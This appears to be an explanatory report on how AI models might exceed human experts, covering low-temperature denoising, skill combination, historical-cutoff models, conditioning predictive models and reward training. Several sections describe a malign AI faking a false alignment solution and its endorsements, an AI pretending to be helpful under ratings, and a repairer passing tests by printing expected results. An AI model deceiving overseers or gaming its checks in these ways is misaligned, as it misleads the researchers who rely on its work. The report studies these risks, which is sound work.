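The third is interpolation. Suppose one person knows the height of the land at the western end of a line and another knows it at the eastern end. A smooth curve through both people's answers may be more accurate in the middle than either person. In 2023 Cunningham couldn't find a clear-cut question that a language model could answer reliably and no human could. But he mentioned that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. It had presumably combined a little Catalan with facts it had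 learned in other languages.

The fourth mechanism is better priors, meaning better assumptions about what sorts of pattern to expect. Cunningham's thought experiment about Venus is an example. Much simpler systems provide some real precedent. From the 1950s onwards, studies found that linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to past cases, could make better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few facts to weigh.

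The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Someone may recognise a good summary but be unable to write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's judgements of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the human writers may not have been writing to the judges' criteria. This mechanism also needs training by reward, which goes beyond predicting text.

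### How a low temperature removes mistakes

Language models usually choose among words rather than average numbers, so they reduce noise differently, through sampling at a low temperature. Suppose that experts choose the right chess move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that matches these probabilities will also be right 60% of the time. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. After rescaling, the chance of the right move is 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

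Now suppose that 55% of the experts share one wrong answer and the other 45% are right.

| Temperature | Chance of being right, errors spread out | Chance of being right, error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A low temperature makes a model give the most common answer more often, whether or not it is right. It also acts on one token at a time. Two researchers who reach the same conclusion will rarely use the same words, so choosing the most likely next word throughout a long argument may not lead to the most common conclusion.

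Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict human games from the website Lichess one character at a time. The training data included the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. The first network was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

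At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, so the network capped at 1000 was roughly 500 points better than the best player it had learned from. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions in which a weak player might blunder. Over all positions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%.

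The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data. They found that in positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Stronger players apparently share more of their mistakes. This explanation fits the theory well, but three networks is a small sample.

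The theory defines transcendence as a higher average reward than the best expert in the training data gets. It assumes that all the experts face the same distribution of questions, that each is equally likely to answer any of them, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit it perfectly. At a temperature of 1, transcendence is then impossible, because the model's reward R is just the average of the experts' rewards:

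R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(expert i) ≤ max R(expert i)

where k is the number of experts. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the most common answer would do so. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens when a single expert sometimes answers at random, and also when each expert is right about one subject and answers at random about the rest. In both cases the errors are random, and the proofs depend on it.

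Real chess doesn't satisfy all these assumptions. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the network can't learn the most popular move in each one from many players' choices, and must have learned to treat similar positions alike. The experiment is still the clearest demonstration that an imitator can beat everyone it imitates. But many amateurs can reach a rating of 1500, and the researchers state that they found only that the network removed errors, with no evidence that it found solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

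### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to people who know different things. It distinguishes three effects: skill denoising, which is the effect seen in the chess experiment; skill selection, in which a model answers as the relevant specialist would; and skill generalization, in which a model combines knowledge that no single person has all of.

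They tested all three on a network of facts about invented people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them. In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right and a random wrong version of each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common even without a majority.

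In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, mostly in its own subject. With enough experts, the model's accuracy became nearly perfect, provided that they wrote mainly about what they knew. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers a question, g is how likely each expert is to be the one writing about it, and E is the average over questions. Experts who know more about a subject must, on the whole, write more about it. On subjects where the least informed people write the most, a model that imitates everyone will do worse.

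Generalization was harder. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know who governs that town. A test question would then be who governs the composer's birthplace, which neither expert could answer. After training on 80,000 examples of questions that a single expert could answer, a model with a billion weights got 34% of these combined questions right. Guessing from which names tended to occur together got 20%. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, here the town, it got more than 60%. Each step is then a fact that some expert knows, so the problem becomes one of selection.

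Even so, all the answers were in the training data in pieces. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not capture the idea of *skill discovery*", which means acquiring an ability that none of the experts had even in part. New alignment research might require skill discovery.

### Models that have read only old text

We can use past discoveries to test whether a predictor can find something that everyone in its training data missed. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving an AI all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists some of what Einstein had to work with, including an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory of gravity couldn't explain. Almost all physicists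 relied on Newton's theory, so averaging their opinions would only have reproduced it.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore train new models on old text alone.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades later. Given some examples, the model solved a few problems, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In its best-known success, the model was given a function that encoded a message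 by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. This is evidence that it had some notion of an inverse, but inventing a theory would require much more.

The model showed little ability to predict historical events either. Levine and colleagues tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events, using the same kind of penalty as in training, which is larger when the model gives the text a lower probability. The penalty increased for events after 1930, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff dates of several historical models, in a test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025.

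*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a small model was trained on text with an Earth-centred astronomy. The model occasionally produced phrases about the Earth moving, but it never put together a coherent argument for a Sun-centred system. Further training on Earth-centred astronomy reduced explicitly Earth-centred statements from 3.3% of outputs to 1.9%. With results this erratic, the phrases about a moving Earth could easily be accidents.

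None of these results supports the idea that prediction alone leads to discoveries, but they are weak evidence against it because the models are small and their data is poor. Levine and colleagues found that old text transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the training benefit of the same text transcribed by people. A modern model of the same design did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

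A positive result would need careful checking too. Despite filtering, the 1930 model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, presumably from modern introductions or wrongly dated documents. A model that produced relativity might likewise have learned it from a later document. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests also testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no such document could exist.

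### What could help when experts share a mistake

Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and test their ideas on similar models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Noise reduction could still remove mistakes that vary from person to person, such as an algebra error in a proof, but it won't remove an assumption that the whole field accepts.

A low temperature could hide a warning that only a few experts would give. Suppose that one researcher in ten would notice a flaw in a training method, and that a user samples fifty independent reviews of the method from a model that accurately predicts what researchers would write. At a temperature of 1, the chance that at least one review mentions the flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At 0.25, it is less than 1%. A user who suspects that the experts are wrong therefore has reason to use a higher temperature and read the unusual answers,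 although many of those will also be wrong and someone will have to sort them.

If no researcher would notice the flaw, more samples of the same kind won't help, but interpolation might. An economist may have described the same problem in a bonus scheme, and a statistician may know when it arises, even if neither has thought about AI. A model trained on the writing of both could combine their ideas, and the tests with invented facts suggest that it should write out the intermediate steps. Interpolation seems the most promising of the five mechanisms for alignment, since it doesn't require any one expert to have had the whole answer.

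Better priors could help a model predict experimental results, but nobody has yet run experiments on a superhuman AI. Specialization is little use if no specialist has the answer. Tacit knowledge could let a model write proposals that researchers would recognise as good but couldn't have written themselves. However, if those researchers would approve the flawed method, a model that learned from their judgements would tend to recommend it.

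## Can the right prompt draw out better research than people have written?

A prompt can make a text predictor write like a better researcher, including one who doesn't exist. But if the prompt describes a document that people would be very unlikely to produce, the predictor may treat something other than a person as the most likely author, possibly an AI with harmful aims.

A prompt that opens in a specialist's style can raise a model's chance of answering correctly, but not above a real specialist's. To do better, a user might describe a document that today's specialists couldn't have written, such as a paper from 2050 or a solution that every expert has checked. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how well this could work and whether it would be safe.

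### A prompt as evidence about the world

Conditioning means giving a predictor some text and sampling what it expects to accompany that text. Hubinger and colleagues treat the prompt as an observation. An ideal predictor works out what sort of world would contain the prompt, then predicts what else that world would contain:

P(source | prompt) ∝ P(source) × P(prompt | source)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a source is whatever might have produced the text.

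They compare the collection of training data to a camera. People write about some of what happens in the world, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers copy and filter part of that. The model receives only the final text, so to predict it well, the model must estimate the events behind it. These can be past events as well as future ones. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

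Conditioning a model on the right prompt looks powerful. A prompt could describe a researcher starting a project and then ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report, the model would have to estimate what the researcher did during that year. With a good enough predictor, people could read the results of research that nobody had carried out.

However, a user can condition a predictor only on observations, not on facts. A prompt can include a document claiming that a solution works, or a statement to that effect signed by forty experts, but it can't guarantee that the solution works. What the predictor infers from the prompt depends on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that is told Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family.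 It might instead infer that there had been an earthquake if its data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area.

### Early trials with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

People have tried simple versions of this. The trials below are historical demonstrations on models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

Hubinger and colleagues prompted a GPT-3.5 model with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", at a temperature of zero. The model wrote that there was no single solution, then recommended defining the system's goals and developing a framework for its behaviour. This was a reasonable prediction, since a real document with that title would probably contain something similar.

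They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and would offer a comprehensive set of principles and strategies. The attribution made the document more confident, but its opening contained no solution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the result was a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, which need not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

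Each result came from the first attempt at the prompt. The model had also received further training on human feedback. The corresponding base model tended to repeat itself, and the attribution didn't seem to work on it.

In an earlier forum thread about whether language models could help with alignment, a commenter tried a more elaborate prompt. In the prompt, experts had disagreed about the problem until the previous year, when a seminal paper by Smith and Jones persuaded nearly all of them that it could be solved to an exacting standard. The prompt ended just as it began to describe the method. In the model's continuation, Smith and Jones would build a second, "twin" AI to monitor the first and serve as its moral compass. This leaves the problem unsolved, because someone would still have to align the second AI.

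The same commenter had foreseen a deeper problem with prompting for an answer that experts accepted. If the true solution is hard to believe, or if there isn't one, the best match for the prompt may be an appealing but wrong answer.

None of these models could have solved alignment under any prompt, so their failure is weak evidence about more capable models. The trials are more useful for showing how easily a prompt can change a document's claims without improving its content.

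### Fiction, recognisable prompts and false dates

A predictor may treat an impressive document as fiction or a joke. A page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a real textbook or an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues expect that this problem can be solved by adding enough observations that would be unlikely if the document were a joke. For example, the prompt could show the textbook still online on several dates other than 1 April, along with technical reviews, news reports and cryptographically signed statements from researchers.

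But the extra detail can make a prompt easier to recognise as a prompt. The internet contains many prompts that people wrote for language models. If a breakthrough has perfect endorsements but no other source mentions it, the text describing it might look more like one of these prompts than like news. The predictor might then extend the prompt, or write the next entry in a database of prompts.

One remedy is to have a second model reject any prompt that looks artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work against a capable predictor, because some things are easier to check than to fake. For example, nobody can write a prompt containing the correct factors of a huge number that has never been factored, and a predictor could easily spot false ones. They are more hopeful about training a model to predict what would follow if the text were real, even when it is obviously a prompt.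 AI companies have a commercial reason to achieve this, since few customers would pay for a model that extended their questions instead of answering them.

Dating a prompt in the future may also fail to draw out better research, because no training text comes from the future, though many stories and mock encyclopedia articles claim to. The most likely author of a prompt dated 2050 may be someone today pretending to write in 2050, who knows no more than anyone else does now.

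Hubinger and colleagues tested this by asking a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgements were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers had planned to include a trial in which a future date improved the model's answer, but removed it after these tests made them doubt that the effect was real.

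### Tests of dated and labelled training text

Hubinger and colleagues propose two ways to make a predictor forecast real future text. The first is to label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date in the label. If the labels in training are never false, a label should be much stronger evidence of a document's date than a date in the text, which anyone can fake. The second is to train on documents in the order people wrote them, so the model always predicts text from after the period it has already learned. This may teach it to predict only a short way ahead.

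Later research has tested parts of both ideas. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They then put different addresses before commonsense questions. A model with 1.6 billion weights got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

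The addresses didn't have to be real. Gao and colleagues invented suitable ones for several tests, such as factquizmaster.com. Across ten tests, using real or invented addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, while an ordinary model's score rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. So labels can steer a model that has learned to use them. But these gains came from making better use of ordinary knowledge, and the labels gave a document's source, not its date.

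Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments using artificial languages with known rules, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the two did about equally well.

Dates appear to be harder to change than sources. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the current one. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb came next. A past year should lead to "was" and a future one to "will". The current year implied by the model's verb choices is the first year for which present and future verbs become more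 likely than past ones.

Across 351 target years, a prompt stating a new year changed the model's direct answer about the year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its grammar in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years brought the grammatical year to the target in one of eight models. A model can therefore give the year as 2050 while its grammar still matches the period of its training data. This is good evidence that typing a future date into a prompt isn't enough, although the experiment didn't test labels that had been present throughout training, which might work better.

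Researchers have also built models that learn from text in chronological order, mainly to keep later knowledge out of tests on past events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on new text year by year, with a copy saved for each year from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead describes twelve separately trained models, each with 1.3 billion weights and a cutoff between 2013 and 2024.

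In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), models trained only on text from before a cutoff date had to complete a list of American presidents. Those with reported results named none of the presidents elected after their cutoffs, scoring 0 out of 5 or 0 out of 4. The researchers were checking for leaked knowledge, so this was the result they wanted. It is weak evidence about forecasting, because no person in the early 2000s could have reliably named the president elected in 2016 either.

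Levine and colleagues' talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, is a more vivid example. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. David Duvenaud, one of its developers, says in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that such models can't yet work out their own cutoff date. That makes it harder for them to tell a prediction about the future from a story set in the present. Larger models might do better, but none of these experiments gave a model trained on dated text a future date and asked it for research, which is what the proposal requires.

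### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues consider those problems minor compared with what might happen if the predictor treated the document as real. In 1990, anyone who saw an exceptionally strong game of chess would have assumed great human players had played it, but by 2022 they would have assumed a computer had. As AI improves, brilliant alignment research will likewise become stronger evidence that an AI wrote it.

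GPT-3.5 already made this sort of inference in 2023. The researchers had it write an article about the future of AI, then added "This article was written by", which it completed with "an AI writer". When they put the same words before the article instead, it gave the name Sophia. Its later training may have made it more likely to mention AI, so the example is only suggestive.

An AI author isn't necessarily a problem, but a malign AI (one with harmful aims) might publish a false solution to alignment to get people to build something dangerous. A predictor that gave a high probability to such an AI being the author would produce its best guess at the false solution. It could do this without having harmful aims or superhuman ability itself, and without ever having seen a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence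 would write, and whose advice nobody should therefore follow.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a predictor sees a document that claims to solve alignment and could have come from any of three sources. Each source's starting probability is the chance that it exists and produces such a document. The prompt then adds strong endorsements, and the predictor multiplies each starting probability by the chance that a document from that source would receive them.

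| Source | Starting probability | Share at first | Chance of endorsements | New probability | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who overclaims | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.9% |
| Person with a real solution | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7% |
| Malign AI | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 94.3% |

To get the shares, the predictor divides each probability by the total in its column. As the user intended, the endorsements almost rule out an overclaiming author and make a real human solution about 470 times as likely. But they also raise the malign AI's share from about 0.1% to about 94%, because the AI started out ten times as likely as a real solution and could always fake the endorsements.

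More endorsements of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Even if they ruled out the overclaiming author, the real solution's share would reach only 4.8%. The user would need evidence that an honest researcher could produce more easily than a malign AI could.

The result depends heavily on the malign AI's starting probability. If that were 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁷, the malign AI would end with less than 2% and the real solution would have 82%. Ordinary training has almost no effect on which of these numbers a model learns, because events this rare have a negligible effect on the average penalty. The table also leaves out AIs with good aims, and including them would reduce the malign AI's share.

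More generally, let h be the probability that people alone would produce everything the prompt describes, and let m be the probability that a malign AI exists and would fake it. If these are the only explanations, the malign AI's share is

m / (m + h)

Each impressive detail in the prompt reduces h. If a malign AI could fake anything, m would stay the same, so the AI's share would grow and would pass one half when h fell below m. This limits how improbable a user can make a prompt before it becomes dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning overestimates the malign AI, because it assumes that the AI would know exactly what the prompt would say and would always match it. If the AI might get some details wrong, m falls too.

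### Keeping the predicted author human

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to push the limit back.

A prompt could describe a world in which AI progress has stopped. A disaster might have destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or a solar flare might have wrecked the power grid. Another suggestion is a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work for many years. The imaginary researchers wouldn't need to be able to use their results, since people in the real world could. Such a disaster makes it less likely that someone builds a malign AI afterwards, but a malign AI might already exist and be faking the reports of the disaster. The user also has to guess what probability the predictor assigns to the disaster. If it predicts international politics better than the user does, it may assign nuclear war a much lower probability than the user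 would.

Developers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that it predicts writing from a time when a hidden superintelligence would have been much less plausible. The model would miss a lot of data, including recent alignment research. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

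Their work also shows how hard it is to keep the influence of modern AI out of such a model. They found that AI transcription software tended to insert modern facts into old documents. They also used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge their model's answers while training it to hold conversations, and a smaller version answered in listicles after this training.

Developers could instead train a model on all the available data and ask it about an altered past. But data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt describes one, a model trained on that data may treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that something has falsified the record.

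Dividing the work into short, separate tasks would keep each prompt plausible. A user might ask for a hundred pieces of research, each of which a small group could complete in a month. This doesn't suit research in which each step depends on the one before. Pasting the first month's results into the next prompt would make that prompt less plausible, because a month of research is less likely to appear overnight than to take a month. After several rounds, the prompt would contain years of work with no apparent source.

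A small risk per run can become a large one over many runs. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of predicting a malign AI, the chance that at least one of a thousand runs will is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the runs might not be independent. If the predictor's answer to whether such an AI exists is already fixed, either all the runs will be affected or none will, so repeating them adds little risk.

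The simplest response is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a list of prompts that describe less and less likely situations, then stopping when the answers no longer improve. Going further would add risk without benefit, because the model is already doing the best work it can. By this reasoning, nobody should ask for a full solution to alignment until a model can write one. It would be safer to ask for the work of one real researcher who had slept well and was in a good mood. The quality of a researcher's work varies a lot from day to day, so a long series of someone's best days could be very useful. However, someone has to judge when the answers have stopped improving, which is difficult for alignment research.

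The remaining suggestions have similar gaps. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a malign AI might persuade people to write text for it. A prompt could describe a world in which companies build AI by a safe method, but the user would have to know which methods are safe. A predictor might also give some probability to its training data having come from a simulation, whose operators could make anything happen next. Hubinger and colleagues think no prompt could fix this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in the simulation, so they would try to prevent the problem during training.

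### The limit of careful conditioning

Even if all of these methods worked, they would do so only up to some level of ability. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a conceivable group of highly capable people could do without AI, under perfect conditions and in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a prompt requires more than that, the answer's author can hardly be human, so the predictor will almost certainly predict what an AI would write.

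This limit is still high, because such a group doesn't need to have existed and its work could be better than anything in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues hope that AI below this limit could help people align later, more capable systems.

The limit is on what a user can obtain safely, and a model may not be able to reach it. To predict the result of five years of research, a model has to find that result or something close to it. A prompt can't supply an ability the model lacks, however convincingly it describes the researchers. Conditioning is therefore most useful in a fairly narrow range, where a model can do better research than people have done but not better than they conceivably could.

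### Modelling a distribution over text

One of the paper's co-authors had earlier proposed a related approach that relies less on any single prompt. It would use a system whose only task is to assign the right probability to each possible continuation of a text. This task is easier to specify than human values, and in some ways easier than truthful answering. A system rewarded for accurate answers might list correct but useless details, because those are easiest to get right.

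The probabilities matter because the most likely text can be very atypical. The most likely total of two dice is seven, but a long series of throws will almost never be all sevens. Similarly, after a headline, a single short story might have half the probability, with the other half split among a thousand news reports. A program that always chose the most likely continuation would give the story every time, whereas sampling would give a news report half the time.

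The proposal follows a scheme sketched after GPT-3 appeared, in which a model helps with alignment research and is then trained again on the results. Developers would examine the model's internal workings for signs that it was planning ahead. Researchers would give it only ordinary tasks, such as criticising a paper or expanding an outline into a draft.

The prompts would stay close to real documents. A prompt with probability p provides −log₂ p bits of selection, so an outline with probability 1/16 provides 4 bits. The endorsed solution in the earlier table had a total probability of about 10⁻⁷, or about 23 bits. The more bits a prompt uses, the more it magnifies small errors in the model's original probabilities. A wrong estimate of how common malign AIs are would have little effect on an outline, but it could determine which author the model predicts for the endorsed solution.

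The proposal's main weakness is that nothing in it rewards useful research. If a prompt describes a world that has solved alignment, the most likely such world may be one where the problem was easy, and its solution might not help in the real world. One critic pointed out that Minerva, a language model that did surprisingly well at mathematics, had learned from a huge number of examples of good mathematical reasoning. There is no comparable collection of examples of people solving problems like alignment. The proposal's author agreed that prompting alone probably wouldn't produce a textbook from the future, and put more hope in repeated small steps.

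Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about that repetition. If developers train a model on its own research, AI will have written some of the training text, and the model will correctly predict AI authors more often. This could also lead to self-fulfilling predictions. The original proposal suggests arranging models in a strict order, in which each learns only from earlier ones and the first learns only from people. No model would then have to predict itself, but all the later models would still learn from text by AIs.

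### Models with further training

Chatbots and agents have had a lot of training since they were pure predictors, so it isn't obvious that any of this applies to them. Hubinger and colleagues consider whether reinforcement learning from human ratings is itself a form of conditioning. The result would then be the same predictor, conditioned on people rating the text highly.

A mathematical argument supports this. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, training then multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with the text's reward. The endorsements in the table worked the same way. If people rate convincing solutions highly, and a malign AI would write convincing ones, the ratings will favour the malign AI for the same reason the endorsements did.

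Actual training can depart from this ideal. Models often settle on a few kinds of response where the calculation predicts a wider variety. Training might also repurpose the parts of a network that predict how people plan, so that they choose the model's own outputs. The model would then be an agent, and a carefully worded prompt would not guarantee safety. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered the conditioning view plausible but uncertain.

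Even if the view is correct, we can't tell from ratings which observation the training has added. A helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful could get the same scores. Developers also usually train chatbots to say that they are AIs, although Hubinger and colleagues recommend predicting humans. According to Marks and colleagues, a chatbot's answers come from an AI character called the Assistant. If so, an elaborate story about human researchers might do little to change which author the model predicts, and the character's own aims would matter more.

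The study of current years suggests that further training can leave earlier behaviour in place. Before fine-tuning, two open OLMo2 models gave different years depending on how the question was worded. Afterwards, both consistently said that it was 2023, but the year implied by their grammar had formed during the original training and persisted. These were small models, and the year is a much simpler matter than authorship. Still, a base model's inference may likewise survive in a chatbot, even if the chatbot gives a different answer when asked about it.

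Hubinger and colleagues suggest some direct tests of whether a model attributes work to a person or an AI. Researchers could show it an expert's work and an amateur's and ask who produced each, or tell it that someone has developed a very advanced technology and ask who was responsible. For a chatbot, they would also need to check whether its advice changes along with its answer about authorship, because it could name an AI as the author and still give the same advice.

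## Does training by reward take answers beyond the human level?

Training by reward can take a model's answers beyond anything people have written, as long as there is a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, and another AI system disproved a conjecture in geometry that most experts believed. If the reward is people's approval, the same training makes answers more convincing, whether or not they are right.

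### A different target

In pre-training, a model is trained to give a high probability to whatever a person wrote next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to increase the average score. The answers don't have to match any human text.

One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the results. Each answer gets an "advantage":

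advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

In the earlier example, 60% of people give the wrong answer A, 35% give the wrong answer B, and 5% give the right answer C. Suppose a model that matches these people answers 20 times and gets C once. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The right answer then has an advantage of about 4.4, and each wrong answer has about −0.23. Pre-training would hold C at 5%, but training by reward keeps raising that share until the model almost always answers C.

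The method needs at least one correct answer to each question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all 20 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Ratings and exact checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick which of two answers they prefer. A separate model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the output, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution, running a test suite on code, or checking a proof. Training with verifiable rewards is now the dominant way to build reasoning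 models and agents.

An exact check covers only what it inspects. A test suite tries only some inputs, so the software repairer at the start of this report could pass by printing the expected results. A program that compares only final answers will reward a lucky guess. Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies every step of a proof, so people only have to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

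### The reward formula

With the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from the base model, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ P_new(x) ln(P_new(x) / P_old(x))

where x runs over all possible answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the new model's probabilities equal the old ones. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The best possible result is

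P_new(x) = P_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If P* is the probabilities the formula gives, the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of P_new from P*. Training can't change Z, so the best it can do is match P*, which makes the divergence zero.

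Here is the formula applied to the same question with β = 0.2. An exact check gives a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the other answers. The approval reward for each answer is the share of people who would approve of it, assuming people approve only of the answer they would have given.

| Answer | Before training | Reward from exact check | After | Reward from approval | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
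| A (wrong) | 60% | 0 | 7.2% | 0.60 | 85.3% |
| B (wrong) | 35% | 0 | 4.2% | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| C (right) | 5% | 1 | 88.7% | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The exact check takes the right answer from 5% to almost 89%. Approval makes it about a tenth as likely as before.

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, and this is the mathematical basis for Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that this kind of training may be another form of conditioning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues (2022) imagine observing that a text is good, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Updating the base model's probabilities on that observation gives exactly the formula above.

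With a proof checker, the observation is that the proof passed, which is much better evidence than the endorsements in the earlier example prompt. A malign AI could fake an endorsement, but it could only get past a sound checker with a valid proof.

The formula describes ideal training with a penalty, and many developers now leave the penalty out. Without it, a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that keeps all the base model's correct solutions in their original proportions. The conditioning view therefore fits today's reasoning models less naturally than it fits the chatbots of 2022.

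### A thousand attempts at a proof

Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker recognises it. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ᵏ

If each independent attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1,000 attempts and about 95% in 3,000. Nobody has to read the failures, and no human needs to have written the proof before. The proof checker compares each attempt with the rules of logic, not with human text, so it will accept a valid argument that no mathematician would have thought of.

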